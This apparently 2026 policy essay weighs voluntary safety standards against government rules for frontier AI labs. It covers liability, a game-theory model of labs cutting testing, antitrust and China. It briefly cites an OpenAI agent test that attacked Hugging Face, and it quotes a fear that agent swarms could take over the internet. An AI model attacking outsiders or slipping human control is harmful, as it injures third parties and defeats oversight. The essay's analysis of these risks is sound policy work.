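Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a short version of the incentive premise at the signing of the White House accord: "Safety is how trust is earned." His argument is reasonable for harms to customers. If an AI assistant invents legal cases or deletes a company's files, the customer notices and can switch to a rival. Large businesses test products before buying them and can write penalties into their contracts. A developer therefore has good commercial reasons to make its models reliable, even if no law requires it.

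Markets do much less about harms to third parties, people who neither sold nor bought the product. Economists call these harms externalities. Hugging Face suffered from a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, and it could not protect itself by taking its business elsewhere. If a terrorist started an epidemic with a model's help, the victims could not protect themselves that way either.

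Customers may even reward the less careful developer. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will also block some harmless ones, and a biology student who keeps getting refusals, and never sees the attacks the filter prevents, may well try another company's model.

The best reply is that, besides customers, developers need employees, who often care about strangers, and they need to avoid terrible publicity. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how Anthropic uses these needs to start what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

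This mechanism is plausible, and it could protect third parties as well as customers. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he concedes that the race to the bottom is also "very real". Recruits can respond only to practices they have heard of, so a developer might copy a rival's published safety framework to attract staff while quietly spending less time on the tests.

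OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is better evidence for the reply, because it hurt the company. Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Evidently, a developer can react strongly to harming an outsider. But OpenAI reacted after the attack, which the same incentives had failed to prevent. If the harm were as large as an epidemic, reacting afterwards would be too late.

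### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to third parties. In the United States, people can generally sue a company whose carelessness injured them, and some rules on defective products do not require proof of carelessness. Sacks relied on this sort of accountability at an event in September 2026, when he argued that existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools, as White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. At the same event, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it was "too easy" to blame an agent for an attack and conclude that nobody was responsible, and he wanted whoever is responsible to be held accountable.

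The attack on his company is close to an ideal case for liability because the victim was easy to identify, and OpenAI had disclosed what its agents did and could easily afford to pay for the damage. Liability also works reasonably well for leaks of personal data or a faulty product that loses a business money, though contracts often limit what a customer can recover.

Liability works less well when the cause is hard to prove. Someone who builds a biological weapon with a model's help will probably have used textbooks and other software too. The victims would have to show that the weapon would not have been built without the model, and a court might blame the criminal alone. A company also can't pay more than it owns, which limits what liability can do about the largest harms.

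Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year, so its benefit to society is 20 times its cost. But if the developer has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $100 million a year. If the victims also have only a one in four chance of winning in court, that falls to $25 million, and the safeguard costs the developer more than it saves.

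A richer company has more reason to be careful. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A developer that could pay out $1 trillion would want the safeguard in this example even if it had only a one in four chance of losing the case. But a company doesn't hold its valuation in cash, and much of that value would disappear on the day of the disaster.

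Insurance can make more money available to victims. An insurer may also inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more, so it acts a little like a private regulator. Insurance works well for losses that are common enough to price and do not all happen at once. But insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and a single flaw in a popular model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day.

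Insurers usually exclude such risks or cap what they will pay, and no policy can compensate people who have died. If the developer in the example had a $10 billion policy, the safeguard would save its insurer about $2.5 million a year on average, so no insurer would give a discount big enough to cover a $50 million safeguard.

A legislature could strengthen these incentives by requiring developers to carry more insurance or by making it easier for victims to prove their case. Both might be good ideas, but they are government rules, so they don't help show that voluntary standards are enough.

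### Two labs and one safety standard

Competition can push even a fairly responsible developer to lower its standards. For example, two labs might each be deciding whether to keep or cut a safety standard, such as a month of testing before every release. The profit figures below are made up.

| | Lab B keeps the standard | Lab B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps the standard** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
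| **Lab A cuts it** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps the standard, A gets 8 by cutting and 6 by keeping. If B cuts, A gets 3 by cutting and 2 by keeping. So A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both cut and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had kept the standard. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither lab is greedy or stupid.

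An expected penalty above 2 makes keeping the standard the better choice for a lab whatever its rival does, because cutting gains the lab 2 if the rival keeps the standard and 1 if the rival cuts. If a regulator catches one cut in five, the fine has to be more than 10, which exceeds the 8 that the lab earned by cutting.

But labs release models repeatedly, so they may be able to discipline each other without a regulator. Suppose both keep the standard until one detects the other cutting, and then both cut for good. Let *q* be the chance that a rival detects a cut, and *w* the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with this one. If *w* is 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

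A lab that cuts once gains 2 immediately. If its rival detects the cut, the lab then gets 3 instead of 6 in every later round. That loss is worth 3*w* + 3*w*² + 3*w*³ and so on, which adds up to 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the standard is stable if the gain is no bigger than the expected loss:

2 ≤ *q* × 3*w*/(1 − *w*)

Rearranging this gives:

*w* ≥ 2/(2 + 3*q*)

If rivals always detect a cut, *w* needs to be only 0.4, so even quite impatient labs can cooperate. If they detect half of all cuts, *w* has to be about 0.57, and if they detect one in five, about 0.77. If they never detect any, *w* would have to be 1, so cooperation fails for any lab that values the future less than the present.

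The weight a lab puts on the next round depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks a next round is. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will win the AI race for good before the next release, its weight can be at most 0.7. At that weight, it would still keep the standard if rivals detected every cut, but it would cut if they detected only one in five. This is worrying for AI because the labs that most expect a sudden breakthrough have the least reason to care how rivals respond later.

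Verification therefore matters even without fines. Rivals can see when a lab releases a model and what the model can do, but they can't easily see whether the lab tested it for four weeks or one. Embedded evaluators like Anthropic's would detect many more cuts to testing than readers of a published report could. They could also confirm that an honest lab had kept its word, so that its rivals didn't abandon the standard because of a rumour. If one apparent violation is enough to end cooperation, a false alarm in one round out of twenty would end it after about twenty rounds on average.

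### Where the model misleads

There are more than two frontier labs, and one defector can ruin an agreement. If five labs each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a standard, the chance that all five keep it is about 59%. Meta was an obvious candidate to defect from a joint slowdown. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thought Mark Zuckerberg certainly wanted no part of a cartel like that of the oil-exporting countries, and that cutthroat competition seemed ingrained in technology executives.

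American labs also have rivals in other countries. If two of them slow down while a Chinese lab catches up, each may get much less than 6. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, said that expecting China to copy American restraint was "extremely naive". He was arguing against strict laws, but his point applies at least as strongly to voluntary standards, because a Chinese company would have no more reason to follow an American industry code than an American statute.

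The two labs in the model are equally strong, unlike real labs. Suppose one lab is behind and gets only 4 when both keep the standard, while its other payoffs stay the same. It now gains 4 instead of 2 by cutting, and loses only 1 in each later round when its rival stops cooperating. It will keep the standard only if its weight on the next round is at least 0.8, even if rivals always detect a cut. A leader will generally find a slowdown more attractive than a lab that still hopes to catch up will. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed pacing it. His enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to how other labs will behave, even if it was sincere.

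The model also leaves out catastrophe, which could change the answer in either direction. Suppose cutting adds a 1% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 300. The expected loss is 3, which is more than the 2 that a lab gains by cutting, so a lab that bore the whole loss would keep the standard without any penalty. But if the lab has only 100 to lose, its expected loss is 1 and it would still cut. People at the lab might also put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, and the lab with the most optimistic staff would be the most likely to cut. In a repeated game, punishment also can't work if the disaster leaves no one to carry it out.

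### What developers say about slowing down

The model predicts that labs will prefer slowing down together to slowing down alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said almost exactly that in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

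Frontier lab employees wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, according to the text thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In the model's terms, they wanted a way to detect cuts and coordinate before deciding whether to use it.

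Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The letter is strong evidence that people inside the labs think they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. It is weaker evidence that they are in one, because a lab that doesn't want to slow down can also use "our rivals would overtake us" as a convenient excuse.

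On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

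The three steps of Amodei's plan fit the model quite well. Every frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

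Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders responded within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

These statements were surprising, but making them required little sacrifice. In the model, a lab that plans to break the standard gains just as much as an honest one from persuading its rival to keep it, so both would endorse the idea. OpenAI's next actions were mixed. Altman put off selling its shares to the public, saying the company had too much safety work to do. But according to Basu, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and on 29 September it launched a range of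 products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

Sacks, unimpressed, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suited them. Vice President JD Vance made a similar point: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

This is a good test for anything a lab could do by itself without losing much, such as admitting evaluators. But it is an unfair test of whether a lab sincerely wants a slowdown. A lab that keeps the standard while its rival cuts gets 2 instead of 3, so it could want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Sacks was also among those warning that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up, which gives American labs a reason not to accept his dare.

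Amodei acknowledged the same limit, writing that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Without China's cooperation, even a perfectly enforced American agreement could therefore provide only limited extra time.

Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its next AI system in November, which doesn't quite fit the model. Reputation, conscience or a comfortable lead may have made keeping the standard worth more than 2. But the delay was short, and no major rival had promised to match it. Voluntary standards might be enough for harms that customers notice. For rare and severe harms to outsiders, they would need good verification, few defectors and labs that expect the race to continue for a long time. Developers do not seem to think those conditions hold.

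### How antitrust law limits agreements

American labs may also break the law if they agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the most harmful agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing their effects on competition.

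Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because businesses can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among AI companies to release models more slowly because racing is dangerous looks similar enough to be a concern.

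The law does not stop a single lab from slowing down. Labs can probably also share safety research and develop common tests, as long as they don't use this work to hide limits on competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Agreeing on how quickly their products will improve is riskier, but it is the agreement the two labs in the model most need.

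On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The alleged victims include paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), who would get less for their money if their subscriptions were meant to include steadily better models and progress slowed.

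The consumers rely almost entirely on what executives said in public, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The consumers treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

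It is far from clear that the plaintiffs can prove an agreement. Four executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and shared safety research may be legal. But the lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Lawyers may advise a lab not to ask whether a plan is legal, in case someone later uses the question against the lab.

A waiver from Congress would remove this risk, but it could also protect an ordinary cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A narrow waiver for discussing test results with a government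 official present would be much harder to abuse than one that let four companies decide together when to release their products.

A government standard would avoid most of this difficulty. If a statute required every lab to test each model for a month before release, the labs would not need to agree with each other to do so. A lab that cut the month short would face a government penalty instead of a breakdown in cooperation.

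## The case against government standards: innovation, China and capture

When Altman told Cruz that prior approval would be "disastrous", he was accepting that rules like Europe's slow developers down, that slower development would cause the United States to lose its lead over China, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent. The argument fails if any of these claims is false. European evidence can support it only indirectly, because the EU does not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

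### Europe's economy

Cruz supported the first step with two figures. According to the Senate Commerce Committee transcript, he said the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. He also said EU firms get only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of what American firms get.

The first figure is about right at market exchange rates, but prices are lower in much of Europe. A 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, put the gap at about 12% in 2023 after adjusting for prices. The American population has also grown faster. Since 1993 it has risen from about 260 million to 340 million, while the population of the countries now in the EU has risen from about 420 million to 450 million. Even if output per person had grown equally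 fast in both places, the American economy would have ended up over 20% larger. Cruz himself attributed the gap to technology and to shale oil and gas, and European internet rules can't explain the part due to shale.

Cruz's 6% matches the European share of AI startup funding in Draghi's report, which puts the American share at 61%. Cruz said the report "directly blames" this gap on Europe's "nasty regulatory approach". Draghi complains about overlapping technology laws, including those on data protection and AI, but he also blames expensive energy, a market still divided by national borders, universities that rarely turn research into companies, and a shortage of venture capital. According to the report, EU funds raise about 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds. Given this shortage, the 6% is roughly what one would expect for European startups in any field.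 Regulation may be one reason capital is scarce, but the AI Act can hardly be, since it entered into force only a few weeks before the report came out.

### Two studies of regulation and innovation

Better evidence comes from economists who studied how companies responded to particular rules. In a 2022 paper on GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

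Most of the missing apps would probably have had few users. But nobody can reliably predict which apps will be hits, so if half of the new ones never appear, some hits are lost too. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janssen and her co-authors estimated that GDPR would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third, not counting the benefits of privacy. They had no similar app store unaffected by GDPR for comparison, so it is hard to rule out that something else in 2018, such as a change in Google's own policies, caused some of the exits.

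Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen had a cleaner comparison in their 2023 paper on France, where companies take on many extra duties to their workers once they have 50 employees. If these duties discourage growth, companies just below the threshold should innovate less, because a successful invention might push them over it. The share of companies that innovate does fall sharply just below 50 employees, and these companies also increase their innovation less than others when demand for their products rises. The economists estimated that the rules act like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduce innovation in the whole economy by a little over 5%. They found this reduction only in minor improvements, not in major breakthroughs.

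We can't learn much about frontier labs from either result. Someone who makes a few hundred euros from an app may well give up rather than hire a lawyer, but OpenAI already has plenty of lawyers, and no frontier lab is deciding whether to hire a fiftieth employee. The results are more relevant to startups that build products on frontier models and to small developers that train their own. They are good evidence for exempting small companies from expensive rules.

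Two estimates related to the AI Act's costs have a similar limitation, because neither isolates the cost of the duties on frontier models. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. That might put a small company out of business, but a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in €330,000 in about four minutes. In November 2025, the Commission estimated that its package of digital amendments would save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but the package also covered data and cybersecurity laws.

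In a September 2025 speech, Draghi, a critic of European red tape, said the EU should pause the Act's high-risk rules, but that the code of practice for general-purpose models had clarified what developers had to do. The first step of the argument therefore looks fairly strong for small companies but weak for the companies at the 2025 hearing. A frontier lab would probably lose much more from delay than from paperwork.

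### The cost of releasing a model late

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explains this cost in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Labs spend enormous amounts training a frontier model and recover a significant fraction in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore uses up some of the lab's most valuable time. Ball discloses that OpenAI was about to employ him, but his argument is sound regardless.

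Suppose a new model will earn a lab an extra $300 million a week for 13 weeks, or $3.9 billion in total, until a rival releases something as good. If a regulator delays only this lab by four weeks, the lab loses four of those 13 weeks, or $1.2 billion. But if the rule also delays the rival by four weeks, the lab still gets all 13 weeks, only later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting four weeks for $3.9 billion costs about $30 million. A delay that applies to everyone therefore costs each lab far less than a delay that applies to it alone, unless a foreign rival outside the rule releases a comparable model during those 13 weeks.

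Prices also fall while a lab waits. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that a given level of AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, its price falls by about 16% in four weeks. But the lab's running costs fall too, so its profit may fall by less.

Ball might be exaggerating how much labs depend on their newest models. In August 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) highlighted data suggesting that Fable, then Anthropic's most capable model, brought in only 11% of the company's revenue. Most customers preferred cheaper models. If labs earn most of their money from older models, they have longer to recover their costs, and a month's delay matters less. But this is one figure from a social media post, and the government had suspended access to Fable in June, which probably reduced its sales.

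An unpredictable delay is worse than a long one that a lab can plan for. Ball argued that an executive order from President Trump, supposedly setting up voluntary testing of frontier models, had really created compulsory licensing. He thought events confirmed this when the administration suspended Fable and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional argues that nobody knew what a lab had to do to get permission, including the officials who would grant it. Ball also points out that labs learn how to improve their safeguards by watching how the public uses a model, so holding a model back can slow down safety work. This is a good objection to indefinite restrictions but a weaker one to a fixed month of testing, since the lab could learn from public use soon afterwards.

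### The lead over China

At the 2025 hearing, Cruz asked all four witnesses whether America or China was winning the AI race. Most thought America was ahead, but not by much. Altman said American models were ahead, but by "not a huge amount of time", and Smith expected the race to remain close. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

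A lab could keep training its next model while testers examined the finished one, so a month of testing before each release would mainly delay customers and would not cut a seven-month lead to six. Rules that slow research itself threaten the lead more. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to build the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months. If Chinese labs didn't slow down at all, that would be more than half of an average lead.

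According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei backs three bills that Mowshowitz names, including one on chip security. Limits on chip exports could lengthen the US lead while safety rules shorten it, but it is uncertain how well this would work. Lisa Su, whose company sells chips, warned the senators that China could achieve a great deal with inferior ones.

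The size of the lead also depends on how the race is defined. Smith told the hearing that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely, since 78% of people live in neither China nor the United States. Late releases could hurt America in that race even if its research stayed ahead. But Smith wrote in his prepared statement that other countries would use American AI "only if they can trust it", and credible safety testing might help build that trust.

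Smith said the biggest permitting obstacle for Microsoft's American data centres was a federal wetlands permit, which often takes 18 to 24 months. If lost time is the main worry, speeding up such permits is a more sensible first step than opposing model testing.

### China's own approval system

China's system is much closer to prior approval than the EU's. Since August 2023, any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although the Chinese term for this process is "filing", in practice officials test the service themselves, and the company waits for them to accept the filing before it launches.

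The accompanying technical standard requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to undermining the socialist system, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Another 500 must be questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a chatbot that refuses everything can't pass. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, about five weeks before Cruz warned that prior approval would harm America in its race with China.

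China's progress shows that a country can require approval for public AI services and still compete near the frontier, but not that approval imposes little burden. The Chinese rules exempt research and services that the public in mainland China can't use, so a lab can train a model and sell it abroad without waiting for approval. The review also focuses mainly on what a chatbot says, especially about politics. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon would probably take longer.

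### Whether losing the lead is worse

The third step is to compare the harm from losing the lead with the harm that rules prevent, which Sacks considers small. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." If he is right, even a slightly higher chance of falling behind China could outweigh the benefit of safety rules.

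Even if losing the lead to China would be worse than any AI accident, the case against a rule also depends on how much the rule changes the chance of each. Suppose losing the lead would be three times as bad as a major AI disaster, and a rule raises the chance of losing it by one percentage point while lowering the chance of the disaster by five. The rule then prevents five units of expected harm for every three it causes. With the percentages reversed, it would prevent one unit for every 15 it causes. People who agree about how bad Chinese dominance would be can therefore disagree about a particular rule, and nobody has measured either chance well.

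The two dangers also overlap. If a Chinese lab with weaker safeguards took the lead, the risk of a disaster might also rise, which strengthens Cruz's side. But a rule that makes labs protect their model weights could preserve the lead, because a stolen American model would save a Chinese lab months of work. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and opposes a pause partly for this reason, yet he still wants binding rules. Rejecting every government standard also requires believing that even rules that barely reduce the lead aren't worth having.

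### Two lessons from 1996

Cruz's model for AI policy was the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, including the Telecommunications Act of 1996. He credited this approach with five straight years of record productivity gains and investment growth by 2000.

Tom Wheeler, who ran the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under President Obama, drew a different lesson in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He argues that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 redirected regulation rather than ending it. Congress wanted telephone, cable and broadcasting companies to compete with each other, and told the FCC to stop incumbents from blocking newcomers, which the agency took more than 100 actions to do. The American Enterprise Institute, which is generally friendlier to markets, gives a similar account in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Fischer and colleagues,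 2026). They write that the Act opened almost all communications markets to competition and also provided detailed rules for it.

Big companies still came to dominate. Wheeler notes that mergers reunited much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust case had broken up, and that a couple of national companies absorbed the local cable operators. He concludes that Congress should regulate how dominant AI companies behave rather than specify the technology. He would first require them to give others fair access to essential inputs such as computing power and models, subject to security and safety protections, and then add safety audits and other oversight. This order is debatable, since an auditor can examine a lab's model without the lab having to sell access to its competitors.

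Wheeler also writes that the Act did not address the emerging internet, which is not quite true and makes Cruz's case look weaker than it is. The Act included Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and many people credit it with the growth of American internet companies. But giving AI companies similar protection from lawsuits would undermine the alternative to licensing that some of its opponents prefer. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies.

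The comparison has other limits. Ramzanali (2026) told Cruz's committee in July that the lessons of telecom history were "far from perfect analogs". He added that the boom ended in the dot-com crash, after which the committee investigated fraud and financial engineering. Light rules might have been right for the internet and still be wrong for frontier AI, because a website in 1996 could defraud people or invade their privacy but couldn't help build a biological weapon.

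### The capture argument

The objection that regulation invites regulatory capture could be correct even if there were no competition from China and rules did not slow the leading labs. Large developers may support regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more, or because it restricts open models, which anyone can download and modify.

Sacks made this charge within hours of Amodei's November 2026 essay. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling audits and the rest of the plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", which would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 20% if it is $100 million.

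Large companies can benefit from regulation without having to capture the regulator, as Google and Facebook did after GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that in the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share.

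Sacks's most specific objection was to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says this is about one-hundredth of the computing power of leading models. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour for a chip that does 10^15 operations a second, a training run of that size would cost about $8 million, which many startups could raise. A run of 10^27 operations would cost over $800 million. Legislators who want to cover only the largest companies should set the threshold higher than 10^25, or raise it over time.

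Laws can also exempt companies by revenue. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in the example would pay nothing. A threshold can discourage companies from crossing it, as in France, but few AI companies would give up $500 million in revenue to avoid a $20 million cost. The law can also leave the duties for custom models with the original developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

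Exempting small developers leaves some risks unregulated, and broader exemptions leave more of them. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. An exemption based on revenue would also cover a well-funded lab that trains a dangerous model before it has much to sell.

Amodei's motives are harder to judge than the effects of his proposals. He complained in September that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture because it advocated regulation. A speed limit on the whole industry could help whichever company is ahead, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and according to a passage Mowshowitz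 quotes, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." A company that only wanted a cartel would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's appeal. Some critics who want regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

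The capture argument also works against self-regulation. People fear capture because it lets companies write their own rules and avoid punishment for breaking them, and self-regulation allows both from the start. Karpf called a race between a handful of unencumbered companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Sacks could reply that a captured agency can force a startup to close, while a voluntary code can't. That is a good reason to be more suspicious of licences than of testing requirements, because an agency that can refuse permission has more power to keep rivals out. But voters can pressure Congress to reform a captured agency, make it publish its decisions or replace its leaders, and they have no such power over a company that rewrites its own safety policy.

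## Industry programmes without legal sanctions: chemicals, video games and online platforms

Other industries have regulated themselves for decades, so their records can add to the evidence from theory and a few years of promises by AI companies. Five questions help show how closely each industry resembles frontier AI. The first is how many companies there are, because a few companies can watch each other more easily than a thousand can. The second is whether outsiders can measure the harm, since otherwise nobody knows which companies to blame. The third is whether the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The fourth is how much damage one accident can do, because an industry can learn from small accidents but may not get a second chance after a very large one. The fifth is whether one company's accident hurts its rivals, which would give them a selfish reason to police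 its conduct.

| | Frontier AI | Chemicals | Video games | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of companies** | About a dozen leading developers | About 1,500 in the US | A few big retail chains and many small shops | A handful of very large platforms |
| **Can outsiders measure the harm?** | Poorly | Fairly well for pollution | Easily for sales to children | Poorly for disinformation |
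| **Are the victims customers?** | Often not | Mostly workers and neighbours | Yes, or their children | Partly |
| **Damage from one accident** | Possibly catastrophic | Up to thousands of deaths | Very small | Disputed |
| **Does it hurt rivals?** | Probably | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These answers are rough, but no industry in the table matches frontier AI on every row. Chemicals come closest on accident size and harm to rivals, and online platforms come closest on number of companies and difficulty of measurement.

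### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls showing that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash notes in a book chapter that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

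The main American trade association for chemicals launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. Like most AI safety frameworks, it let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

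Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish each other.

### Pollution

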